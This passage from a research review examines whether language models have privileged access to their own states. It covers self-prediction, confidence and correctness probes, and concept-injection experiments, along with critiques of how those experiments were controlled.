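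The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first fitted a mapping between the two models' hidden states. Much of its disadvantage therefore seems to have come from differences in how the two models represent information. Li and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as privileged access. Singh and colleagues object that it follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space, while any other model has to learn to translate from it. The scores support this objection at least in part, since Llama-3.1-8B's close relatives share its advantage.

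### Grammar and word prediction

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built similarity between models into the test. They used 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and gave them no extra training. Their main subject was grammar, where a model's internal preference is easy to measure. For a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", it is

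direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence. If the model finds the first sentence eight times as probable, its preference is log 8, or about 2.1.

The researchers then asked each model which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. They measured the model's judgment as log P("1") − log P("2"), averaged over both orders of the sentences so that a bias toward answering "1" cancels out. They repeated this with eight wordings of the question, some of which asked about one sentence at a time.

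For every pair of models, including each model paired with itself, the researchers correlated one model's judgments with the other's direct preferences. If a model consults its own probabilities, its judgments should correlate more strongly with its own preferences than with another model's. The most demanding comparison was between versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Easy sentence pairs don't help distinguish models, so the analysis kept only the 294 pairs, out of 1,048, on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

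Models did well on grammar whether tested by their judgments or their probabilities, but on the disputed pairs the two were only weakly correlated, never above 0.25, even within a single model. A model's judgments did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of nearly identical models, its base or chat version, or other models in its family. The correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was only 0.03 lower. Once the researchers adjusted for how closely two models' probabilities agreed, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

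A second experiment had models judge which of two words better continued a text, and found the same pattern. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words. These have no correct continuation, so two models couldn't agree merely because both knew the right one.

Even if a model's judgments draw on its own probabilities, the adjustment for similarity may not show it. Suppose the judgments are a noisy copy of those probabilities, with a correlation of 0.8. If the noise is unrelated to another model's probabilities, the judgments will correlate with that model's probabilities at 0.8 × s, where s is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. For a very similar model with s = 0.95, that gives 0.76. On a graph of match against similarity, all the models would lie on one straight line, with the model itself at the end and no extra jump. The low correlations are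 better evidence than the missing jump that the judgments don't draw on the model's probabilities, since a good copy would have produced high correlations.

A stricter control would use only the prompts on which a model and its near-twin behave differently. If the two agree on 900 of 1,000 prompts, the other 100 are the most informative. Information about how similar models behave would give the model no basis for predicting its own answer over its twin's on those 100. Correctly predicting its own answers there would therefore address the similarity objection, although the model could still do so by rerunning the question.

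### Judging one's own temperature

The other well-known negative result concerns Comșa and Shanahan's example of a model that infers its sampling temperature from its own text. In their August 2025 reply, Song and colleagues asked whether the model that wrote a sentence has any advantage over a reader in inferring the temperature. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 (the maximum is 2).

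The comparison had three conditions. In self-reflection, a model wrote a sentence and judged in the same reply whether its own temperature was high or low. In within-model prediction, the same model judged the temperature afterwards from the sentence and a description of the request, presented as text by an unnamed model. In across-model prediction, a different model did this with the same information. If self-reflection were more accurate than within-model prediction, that would suggest the report drew on something from the act of writing. Higher accuracy in within-model than across-model prediction would suggest that models are better at interpreting their own style.

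Neither advantage appeared, but accuracy was no better than chance in any of the three conditions, so there was no ability to trace to a source. Self-reflection was also at a disadvantage because the writer judged at the temperature being tested, and high temperatures make the judgment itself more random, whereas the readers judged at temperature 0.

The temperature experiment is weak evidence about confidence because the hidden states that produce a token contain signals of uncertainty but not the temperature setting. The software applies temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model could detect a high temperature only indirectly, from the software repeatedly picking tokens to which the model had assigned low probability.

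### Later tests

Later researchers have confirmed that models can learn to predict themselves, but they disagree about whether a model does this better than other models can. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated the self-prediction training on four newer models. On unseen kinds of behavior, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 52.9% to 64.7% for Gemma-4-31B and from 62.2% to 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored between 38% and 43%. They did not train a second model to predict each target, so their results don't show whether a model predicts itself better than another model would.

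In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B could predict both their own behavior and each other's. The task was to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change some behavior, for instance whether renaming two variables in a program would stop a model from misdescribing what the program does. Each predictor was trained on 23,944 examples. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did.

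This conflicts with a result from Li and colleagues, who used the same two models and found a self-advantage on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. Privileged access may be fragile, or a broad task may need more data, because both models must learn the target's general habits before any private information can make a difference. Another possible reason is that self-simulation is harder on the broad task. Predicting the effect of an edit means comparing two responses, often long ones, and Binder and colleagues' models failed at predicting even a single long response.

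*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much explanations of a target model's behavior helped other models predict what the target would do. The target's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even stronger ones. This was also true for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer and so had no private reasoning text to draw on. But every outside explainer came from a different family, so the result is open to the similarity objection.

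### Why training changes the result

Song and colleagues' grammar study found that models not trained to predict their own behavior did so no better than other models could. Binder and colleagues found an advantage only after such training. The findings are compatible, since Binder and colleagues' models could barely predict themselves before they were fine-tuned.

Blandfort and Pawar have the most extensive results on models without such training. They measured how often nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed behaviors such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict their own rates. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behavior at only 0.24 on average. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own behavior slightly more, at 0.28. The average of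 other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35, though averaging also removes some noise. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models, so the models were apparently describing AI assistants in general.

Researchers disagree about what the training adds. It may teach the model to use information already in its hidden states when answering questions about itself. Singh and colleagues warn that it may instead create a mechanism for that one task, in which case the result shows what training can produce rather than what the model could do before. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a property of the next answer is present in the hidden states that produce it, so training only has to connect that property to the report. Under this hypothesis, training can only teach a model as a fact how often it behaves in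 some way across many situations, because that rate is not present in any single run. Consistent with this, the models they trained to predict single answers improved little or not at all at predicting such rates.

If they are right, a model's confidence in a particular answer is among the easier things to train it to report, because it concerns a single question. Whether the answer is correct is a separate matter, because the model has no direct access to the truth.

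Fine-tuning also changes the behavior the model is supposed to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that it changed Llama-3.3-70B so much that the model's predictions partly described its behavior before training. Researchers therefore have to record the target's behavior again after fine-tuning it, as Binder and colleagues did. To find out whether a deployed model's reports draw on its own state, researchers should test that model without further fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned copy that passes shows only that the information can reach the report after training.

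## Testing whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does

An outside predictor has an advantage in this test that it lacked when predicting behavior, because it may be able to answer the question correctly itself. A model that can name Canberra as the capital of Australia can mark "Sydney" wrong without any information about the model that gave that answer. Researchers can remove this advantage by showing both predictors only the question. If they also show the answer being judged, the result depends partly on which predictor is better at answering questions on the subject.

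### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a measure of each kind on Anthropic models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. When the model was shown the answer, they used P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them, so a large model could judge a small model's answers better than its own.

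P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it will answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled as known and 10 labeled as unknown. They gave the model an output for this probability at the last token of the question and fine-tuned the whole model on these labels. The largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on filling in a missing word in a story.

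P(IK) also increased when the prompt included relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. This isn't evidence of privileged access, though, because any reader of the article would make a similar adjustment.

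### Two models trained on different text

P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. They trained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own success on trivia. Because the models mostly got the same questions right, the researchers focused on the test questions that only one of them could answer.

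| Test questions | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions that only it could answer. But each model had trained on labels showing which questions it had answered correctly, so it might have learned from them that it does well on, say, sport. An outside predictor trained on the same labels could have learned this too.

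A second experiment controlled for this by giving both models the same labels. When the labels came from B's record, a predictor that started from B had an AUROC of 0.872 and one that started from A had 0.846. When the labels came from A's record, both scored 0.863. Only the first comparison therefore favors privileged access, and by a small margin.

### A correctness predictor trained on eight models

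Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this second kind of experiment on larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The predictor saw only the question in one condition, and also the answering model's full response in the other.

| Target | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with response |
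|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When the predictors saw the response, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. The predictors' accuracy scores are uninformative because a predictor that always said Llama would be right would score about 78%, as well as either trained predictor.

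The question-only AUROCs are more useful. Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, though only slightly better when the target was Llama. Averaged over both targets, self-prediction scored 0.755 and cross-prediction 0.743. Self-prediction also scored higher in two pairs of smaller models, by 0.009 and 0.005. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, which is fair, but the results are also compatible with an advantage of about 0.01.

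They also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model's correctness. It scored between 0.819 and 0.844 on the other four and 0.794 on itself.

If self-knowledge adds so little, a predictor might do better by learning from the records of many models. Xiao and colleagues built such a predictor.

1. They collected answers to the same questions from eight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, and had another model grade them against the correct answers.
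2. They turned each graded answer into a training example containing the question, the name of the model, its response, and a "yes" or "no" for whether the response was right.
3. They fine-tuned a single copy of Qwen3-8B on all eight sets, each with close to 10,000 examples.
4. On new questions, they took the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

This general predictor had an AUROC of 0.867 for Qwen3-8B's correctness, compared with 0.835 for a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. Its ECE was also lower (0.021 against 0.035). For Phi-3-mini, which was not in the predictor's training data, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a Qwen3-8B trained on Phi-3-mini's record.

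These results show that other models' records are useful, but they are limited evidence about privileged access. The general predictor is a Qwen3-8B, and its training data included Qwen3-8B's answers, so its predictions for that model don't test how well a different model would do. It was also trained on up to eight graded responses to each question, which would help it learn the subject matter as well as how the models tend to answer.

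A record of past results can also help without fine-tuning. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each model a searchable record of its own past tasks, including the confidence it had stated and whether it had succeeded. The method looks up similar tasks on which the model was similarly confident and calculates how often it was right. Another model's record usually worked nearly as well, but it failed where the two models made different errors.

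### Wrong recall that looks like right recall

Even a model's own hidden states may not distinguish a fact from a mistaken association. Llama might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often appear together in its training text. The same association gives the right answer to a question about where Obama studied or worked. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internal processing differs between such errors and correct recall.

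They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts of this type. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention (the mechanism that carries information between tokens) from the subject's name to the point where the model writes its answer. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did on average for right answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. In the unassociated errors, it seems to have had little to recall and produced something plausible.

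A probe on Llama's last hidden state distinguished unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but scored 0.69 on associated errors. The answer's token probability scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse instead of giving a wrong answer. It refused 82% of new unassociated cases after training on unassociated ones, and 33% of associated cases after training on associated ones.

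Associated errors resemble right answers partly by definition, because the researchers picked out the errors that depended on the subject's name as much as right answers do. But a separate intervention, corrupting the hidden states for the name, also affected both in much the same way. Associated errors made up 14% of responses about the most popular subjects and 1% of responses about the least popular.

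Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Information about recall could still give a model privileged information about its correctness. For example, another model that knows an obscure actor well might not be able to predict whether Llama has anything stored about that actor.

### How agreement hides privileged information

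Models tend to get the same questions wrong, partly because some questions are hard for all of them. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most reports of hidden states predicting correctness do not control for a problem's difficulty, even though probes can read difficulty directly from those states. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that hidden states before the answer predict success based on a model-specific kind of difficulty, which differs from difficulty for humans. But other models could still find many of the same questions hard.

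Suppose Gemma and Llama both answer 1,000 questions, and on 800 of them they are either both right or both wrong. An outside predictor has Llama's results but no information about Gemma. If it predicts that Gemma will get exactly the same questions right as Llama, its predictions will be correct for 800 questions.

Now suppose Gemma has a private signal that correctly predicts its own success 80% of the time, whether or not Llama agrees. The signal is correct on 640 of the 800 agreements and 160 of the 200 disagreements, for a total of 800. This ties with the outside predictor, which has no information from inside Gemma. On the disagreements alone, Gemma's signal is correct 160 times and the outside predictor is never correct.

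However, the outside predictor scores zero because we removed every question on which its rule predicted correctly. A coin toss would be right on about 100 of the 200 disagreements, so it would beat the outside predictor too. Selecting disagreements can therefore reveal privileged information, but it also puts the outside predictor at a disadvantage.

### Self-probes and outside probes

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to probes. Their three main models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

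For each target model, the researchers recorded which questions it answered correctly. They then gave the same questions to every model and saved the hidden state of the question's last token at every fifth layer and the final layer. A self-probe predicts the target's correctness from the target's own hidden states, while an outside probe, trained on the same labels, uses another model's hidden states. Neither probe receives an answer, so the outside probe can't check whether the target's answer is right. The outside sources also included an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers but doesn't answer questions.

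Across all questions, the self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better than the outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also the best outside source in 7 of 9 factual comparisons. This suggests that Gemma's hidden states represent questions more usefully in general, rather than containing especially good information about Gemma's own correctness.

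The target and the outside model were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. The researchers therefore scored the unchanged probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The larger datasets had 1,588 to 2,967 such questions per pair of models, while GSM1K had only 142 to 216.

On these questions, the self-probe beat the best outside probe in all nine factual comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. The advantage was about 5% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another outside source, the self-probe led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, and two of the nine differences were no longer significant. Qwen-3-32B's self-probe had similar leads on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka. In mathematics, no model's self-probe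 had an advantage.

The advantage on factual questions was absent in the earliest layers, became reliably positive from around layer 10 to 15, about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the probed layers, and then grew. This fits an explanation based on recall, since Cheang and colleagues found that information about the subject reaches the answer position in the middle layers. On MATH, the difference stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the outside probes were better at most depths. Success in mathematics may depend more on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model.

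Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the question a self-probe needs. They reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, introduced by "This text discusses", and gave that to the target model. Probes on the resulting hidden states kept about three quarters of their original margin over chance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and about half on Mintaka. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from how familiar the model is with the people and things mentioned.

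### Does selecting disagreements create the advantage?

The outside probes in this study aren't given data on which questions their own model got right, so the handicap is milder than in the example with Gemma and Llama. But they may detect signs of whether their model was right. Those signs helped predict the target's success during training because the two models usually agreed, but they favor the wrong prediction on questions where the models disagree.

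Ashuach and colleagues did not retrain the probes on the disagreements, where the target model is right exactly when the outside model is wrong. They argue that a retrained outside probe could succeed on these cases just by reversing its own model's signal. This is a good reason not to retrain, but the handicap remains.

They also consider whether the disagreements are simply harder questions. They argue that harder questions would make both kinds of probe worse by similar amounts, whereas the outside probes got worse by much more. But the handicap would also hurt the outside probes more, so this argument doesn't rule out the handicap as the explanation.

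A better reply is that the self-probe had no advantage in mathematics, even though the models disagreed on at least as large a share of those questions. Selecting disagreements therefore isn't enough on its own to produce the effect. It could still have favored the self-probe on factual questions, where each model's hidden states may contain more information about its own success.

A little algebra shows what the lead can and cannot establish. Because exactly one model is right on each disagreement, an outside probe with an AUROC of 0.47 for the target has an AUROC of 0.53 for its own model. The self-probe's lead is therefore

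lead = (self-probe's AUROC for the target − 0.5) + (outside probe's AUROC for its own model − 0.5).

The first term measures how well the target's hidden states predict the target's success, and the second measures how much signs of the outside model's success distort the outside probe's predictions. A positive lead means at least one term is positive, but not necessarily the first. Adding them can exaggerate how much the target's hidden states reveal about the target.

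The published numbers are enough to estimate both probes' scores roughly. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 was 6.8% of the distance from the outside probe's score to a perfect score, so that distance was 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.5. The outside probe therefore scored 0.50 and the self-probe 0.534. The same calculation for all nine factual comparisons, with Qwen-3-32B included as an outside source, gives averages of about 0.52 for the best outside probe and 0.54 for the self-probe. On all questions, the self-probes scored between about 0.74 and 0.80.

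The outside probes did not fall below chance on average, so the handicap probably doesn't explain most of the lead, although choosing the best outside probe each time makes them look somewhat better. A more serious limitation is that the self-probes, at 0.54, were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of the disputed questions the target would get right. Choosing each probe's best layer raises this to between about 0.53 and 0.59, but that choice also favors lucky results. On GSM1K, choosing layers this way gave the outside probes leads of 0.09 to 0.145 over the three main models' self-probes, which can't come from privileged access.

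A fairer test would use an outside model whose answers played no part in selecting the questions. For example, Qwen's hidden states could be used to predict Gemma's success on the questions where Gemma and Llama disagree. Another test could keep all the questions and measure how much adding the target model's hidden states to the outside model's improves the prediction. The evidence so far supports a small amount of privileged information about factual recall in models of this size, but doesn't support any about mathematics.

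### Probes are not reports

All of the results in *Masked by Consensus* come from probes, which measure what information is available inside a model. The models never reported their confidence. A self-probe could outperform every outside probe even if the model reported 95% confidence in every answer.

Some evidence suggests that probes and self-reports share a source. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and questions about films. Each model answered a question and then said in a separate step whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu selected cases in which the model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A probe that detected correctness should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

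Lu fitted a direction in the hidden states using only the difference between right and wrong answers in one subject, then tested it on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked for its verdict, so the apparent correctness signal partly tracked what the model would later say about its answer. The comparisons cover only a selected set of answers, those the model misjudged, and Lu did not test whether changing the hidden states would change the verdict.

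The comparison between models looks worse for self-reports. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. They tested whether differences in confidence between two models matched differences in performance. For example, if Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should be more likely to answer correctly. This comparison uses both models' reports, so neither model has the disadvantage that the outside probes had.

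The relationship was close to zero, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which were hard and differed in how readily they said yes. One mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could.

Moran and Whiting asked for a single yes or no, mostly before the model had attempted the question, so they may have missed information that a graded report given after answering would contain. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier using surface features of the model's written reasoning predicted success better than the model's own yes or no, so the reasoning contained information that the report left out.

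## Ruling out cues in the input

A model computes its hidden states from the text it reads. If researchers derive a label from those states and ask the model to predict it, the model may be able to work out the label from the text, as any other reader could. One well-known kind of evidence for introspection comes from such experiments, and Singh and colleagues argue that this problem undermines it. They make a different criticism of experiments in which researchers change the hidden states and ask the model whether it noticed. Confidence reports face the same problems, although neither kind of experiment is about confidence, and researchers can use much the same controls.

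### Predicting labels computed from hidden states

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to control it. Its prediction test used Llama-3.1-8B and short first-person sentences about moral or immoral acts.

1. The model read each sentence, and the researchers averaged its hidden states over the sentence's tokens.
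2. They chose a direction in the hidden states and labeled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where its average fell along that direction.
3. They put labeled sentences in a prompt as examples, without explaining the labels.
4. They asked the model to label a new sentence.

One direction came from a probe that distinguishes moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. The model's accuracy rose with more examples and was highest for the moral direction. It was lower for components that captured less variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, but they did not claim that the task shows any ability beyond ordinary learning from examples.

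The sentences include "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved". A probe for morality will label the two differently, and someone who knows nothing about hidden states could guess the rule from the examples.

Singh and colleagues removed this cue by randomly shuffling the moral and immoral labels before training the probe. The new direction still gave every sentence a definite label, which a model with access to its hidden states could in principle learn, but the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning. Accuracy fell nearly to what a model would get by always guessing the more common label. A model with some access might still fail this test, because an arbitrary direction is hard to learn when a hidden state contains more numbers than the prompt has examples. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a version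 of Qwen2.5-7B that accepts prompts long enough to fit the examples needed, and got the same result.

For the principal components, one test was whether the words alone are enough to predict the label. Before its first layer, a model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, which does not depend on the surrounding words. A linear probe on the average of a sentence's embeddings predicted the labels at least as well as the model did from a similar number of examples.

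Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a label closer to confidence. They gave a model a false claim, such as that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and let it reason about who made the car. They then copied hidden states from that reasoning into the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing the "x", and checked whether the model went on to mention Fiat or the right answer, Nissan. They scored how dominant the belief in Fiat was by how many of the hidden states produced "Fiat". They sorted these scores into low, medium and high, showed the model 30 examples, and asked it to predict its own level on other questions. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

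Singh and colleagues trained probes on only the embeddings of two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat". The probes had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they could not detect its false claim. The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of examples at each level.

| Predictor | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
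| The model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Probe on the subject and the false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the true and false answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The probes' results show that the names contain enough information to match the models' performance, so the models' success is not evidence of privileged access. This holds even though the probes learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detect how common the names are.

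Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had tried to rule out such shortcuts. When they inserted a hidden state representing the false answer, without changing the text, the share of questions on which Gemma predicted "high" for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Singh and colleagues reply that the same thing would happen if the model were computing its prediction from the names, because the inserted state would disturb that computation too. This seems right, since the experiment shows that the inserted state affects the prediction but not that the model is monitoring a belief.

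Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their hidden states. The same problem arises there, because a model can raise its "moral" score by writing moral sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tightened the design so that the task required privileged access, and found statistically significant control in only some settings. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguished between what a model could learn from the conversation and what it could learn from its hidden states, and also found limited control.

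### Injecting a concept

Lindsey avoided input cues by changing the model's hidden states instead of the text. To get a direction for a concept such as "bread", he recorded Claude's hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, and added the direction to its hidden states on some trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

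Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production Claude models never reported one. Lindsey checked whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer was no. To test whether the model might claim an injection just so that it could talk about bread, he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded 18% of the time.

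Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, says the mechanism may be shallow and specialized, and notes that models never encounter injections in normal use. He also suspects that the models made up many of the details, such as how the thought felt. He argues that a model must represent some fact about its own state to say yes, but allows that the fact may be only that the thought is unusual in context.

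### A prompt that pushes toward the same concept

In Lindsey's trials, nothing unusual happens unless he injects a concept. A model that detects injections would therefore give the same answers as one that detects anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials, which they call the "gaslight" condition, in which the two should answer differently. They injected nothing into the hidden states and began the prompt with twenty sentences promoting a concept, telling the model, for instance, that it was obsessed with sushi and that sushi was the key to happiness.

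They first had the models say only whether there was an injected thought. The table shows how often three of the models reported one.

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Concept in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injected thought over four times as often when the concept was in the prompt as when the researchers had injected it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern most clearly, also reported injected thoughts when the concept was only in the prompt.

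However, the models may have reported an injected thought about sushi because it was an easy way to follow the prompt's instruction to bring up the concept in every response. They also had no way to answer that the prompt was directing them toward a concept.

The next experiment is more convincing because it let the models say that the researchers had manipulated the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers with one version of the instructions:

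| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Put the concept in the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama reported an injection most often when there had been one, so its answers weren't random. But it also reported prompt manipulation more often after an injection than after a prompt manipulation. We would expect this if the model detected how unusual its state was but not why, and injection disturbed that state more than prompt manipulation did. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

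Singh and colleagues conclude that success on Lindsey's test is not evidence that a model tracks interventions on its hidden states, but they do not conclude that models can't introspect. Their criticism is weaker against Lindsey's own position, which allows that a model may detect only that something is unusual. They also could not test Claude because it is a closed model. Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence word for word and separately name a concept he had injected over it, so they don't always confuse injected concepts with text.

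### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models detect injections but argue that the models do not identify what was injected. They ran Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent responses, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

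"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, but they should have been related to the injected concept if the models had partial access to it.

Three further experiments separate detecting an injection from naming the concept:

- The researchers made the model appear to have said the concept word, such as "Bread", before the question. This improved naming more than detection, by as much as 18 percentage points compared with 11 for Qwen.
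- They stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in a middle or late layer.
- They measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model detects that something is wrong and then guesses which concept was injected. It sometimes guesses correctly because the injection makes the model more likely to write the word for that concept in any conversation.

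The controls also show how much detection depends on the prompt. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the more favorable settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported its own injections more often, so these false claims do not account for the whole effect.

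When the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason but the researchers had injected nothing, neither Qwen nor Llama ever reported an injection. This shows that these models don't treat everything strange as an injected thought. The result is compatible with what Singh and colleagues found, because one odd word is a much weaker disturbance than twenty sentences about sushi.

### Whether there is a dedicated mechanism

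*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) also traces how injections lead to reports in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers found a group of features, or recurring patterns in the model's processing, that promote the answer "no" by default, which they call gates. An injected concept activates many other features, each of which slightly suppresses the gates. When the researchers reset the main gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on mostly different parts of the model.

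Some of their evidence addresses the worry that certain concepts simply push the model toward "yes". If a single direction controlled the answer, injecting the opposite of a direction that triggers a report should make a report less likely. But for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tried, injecting the difference between the two concepts triggered reports whichever concept was subtracted from the other.

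The ability to detect injections also appears to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one, so its reports did not distinguish between the two.

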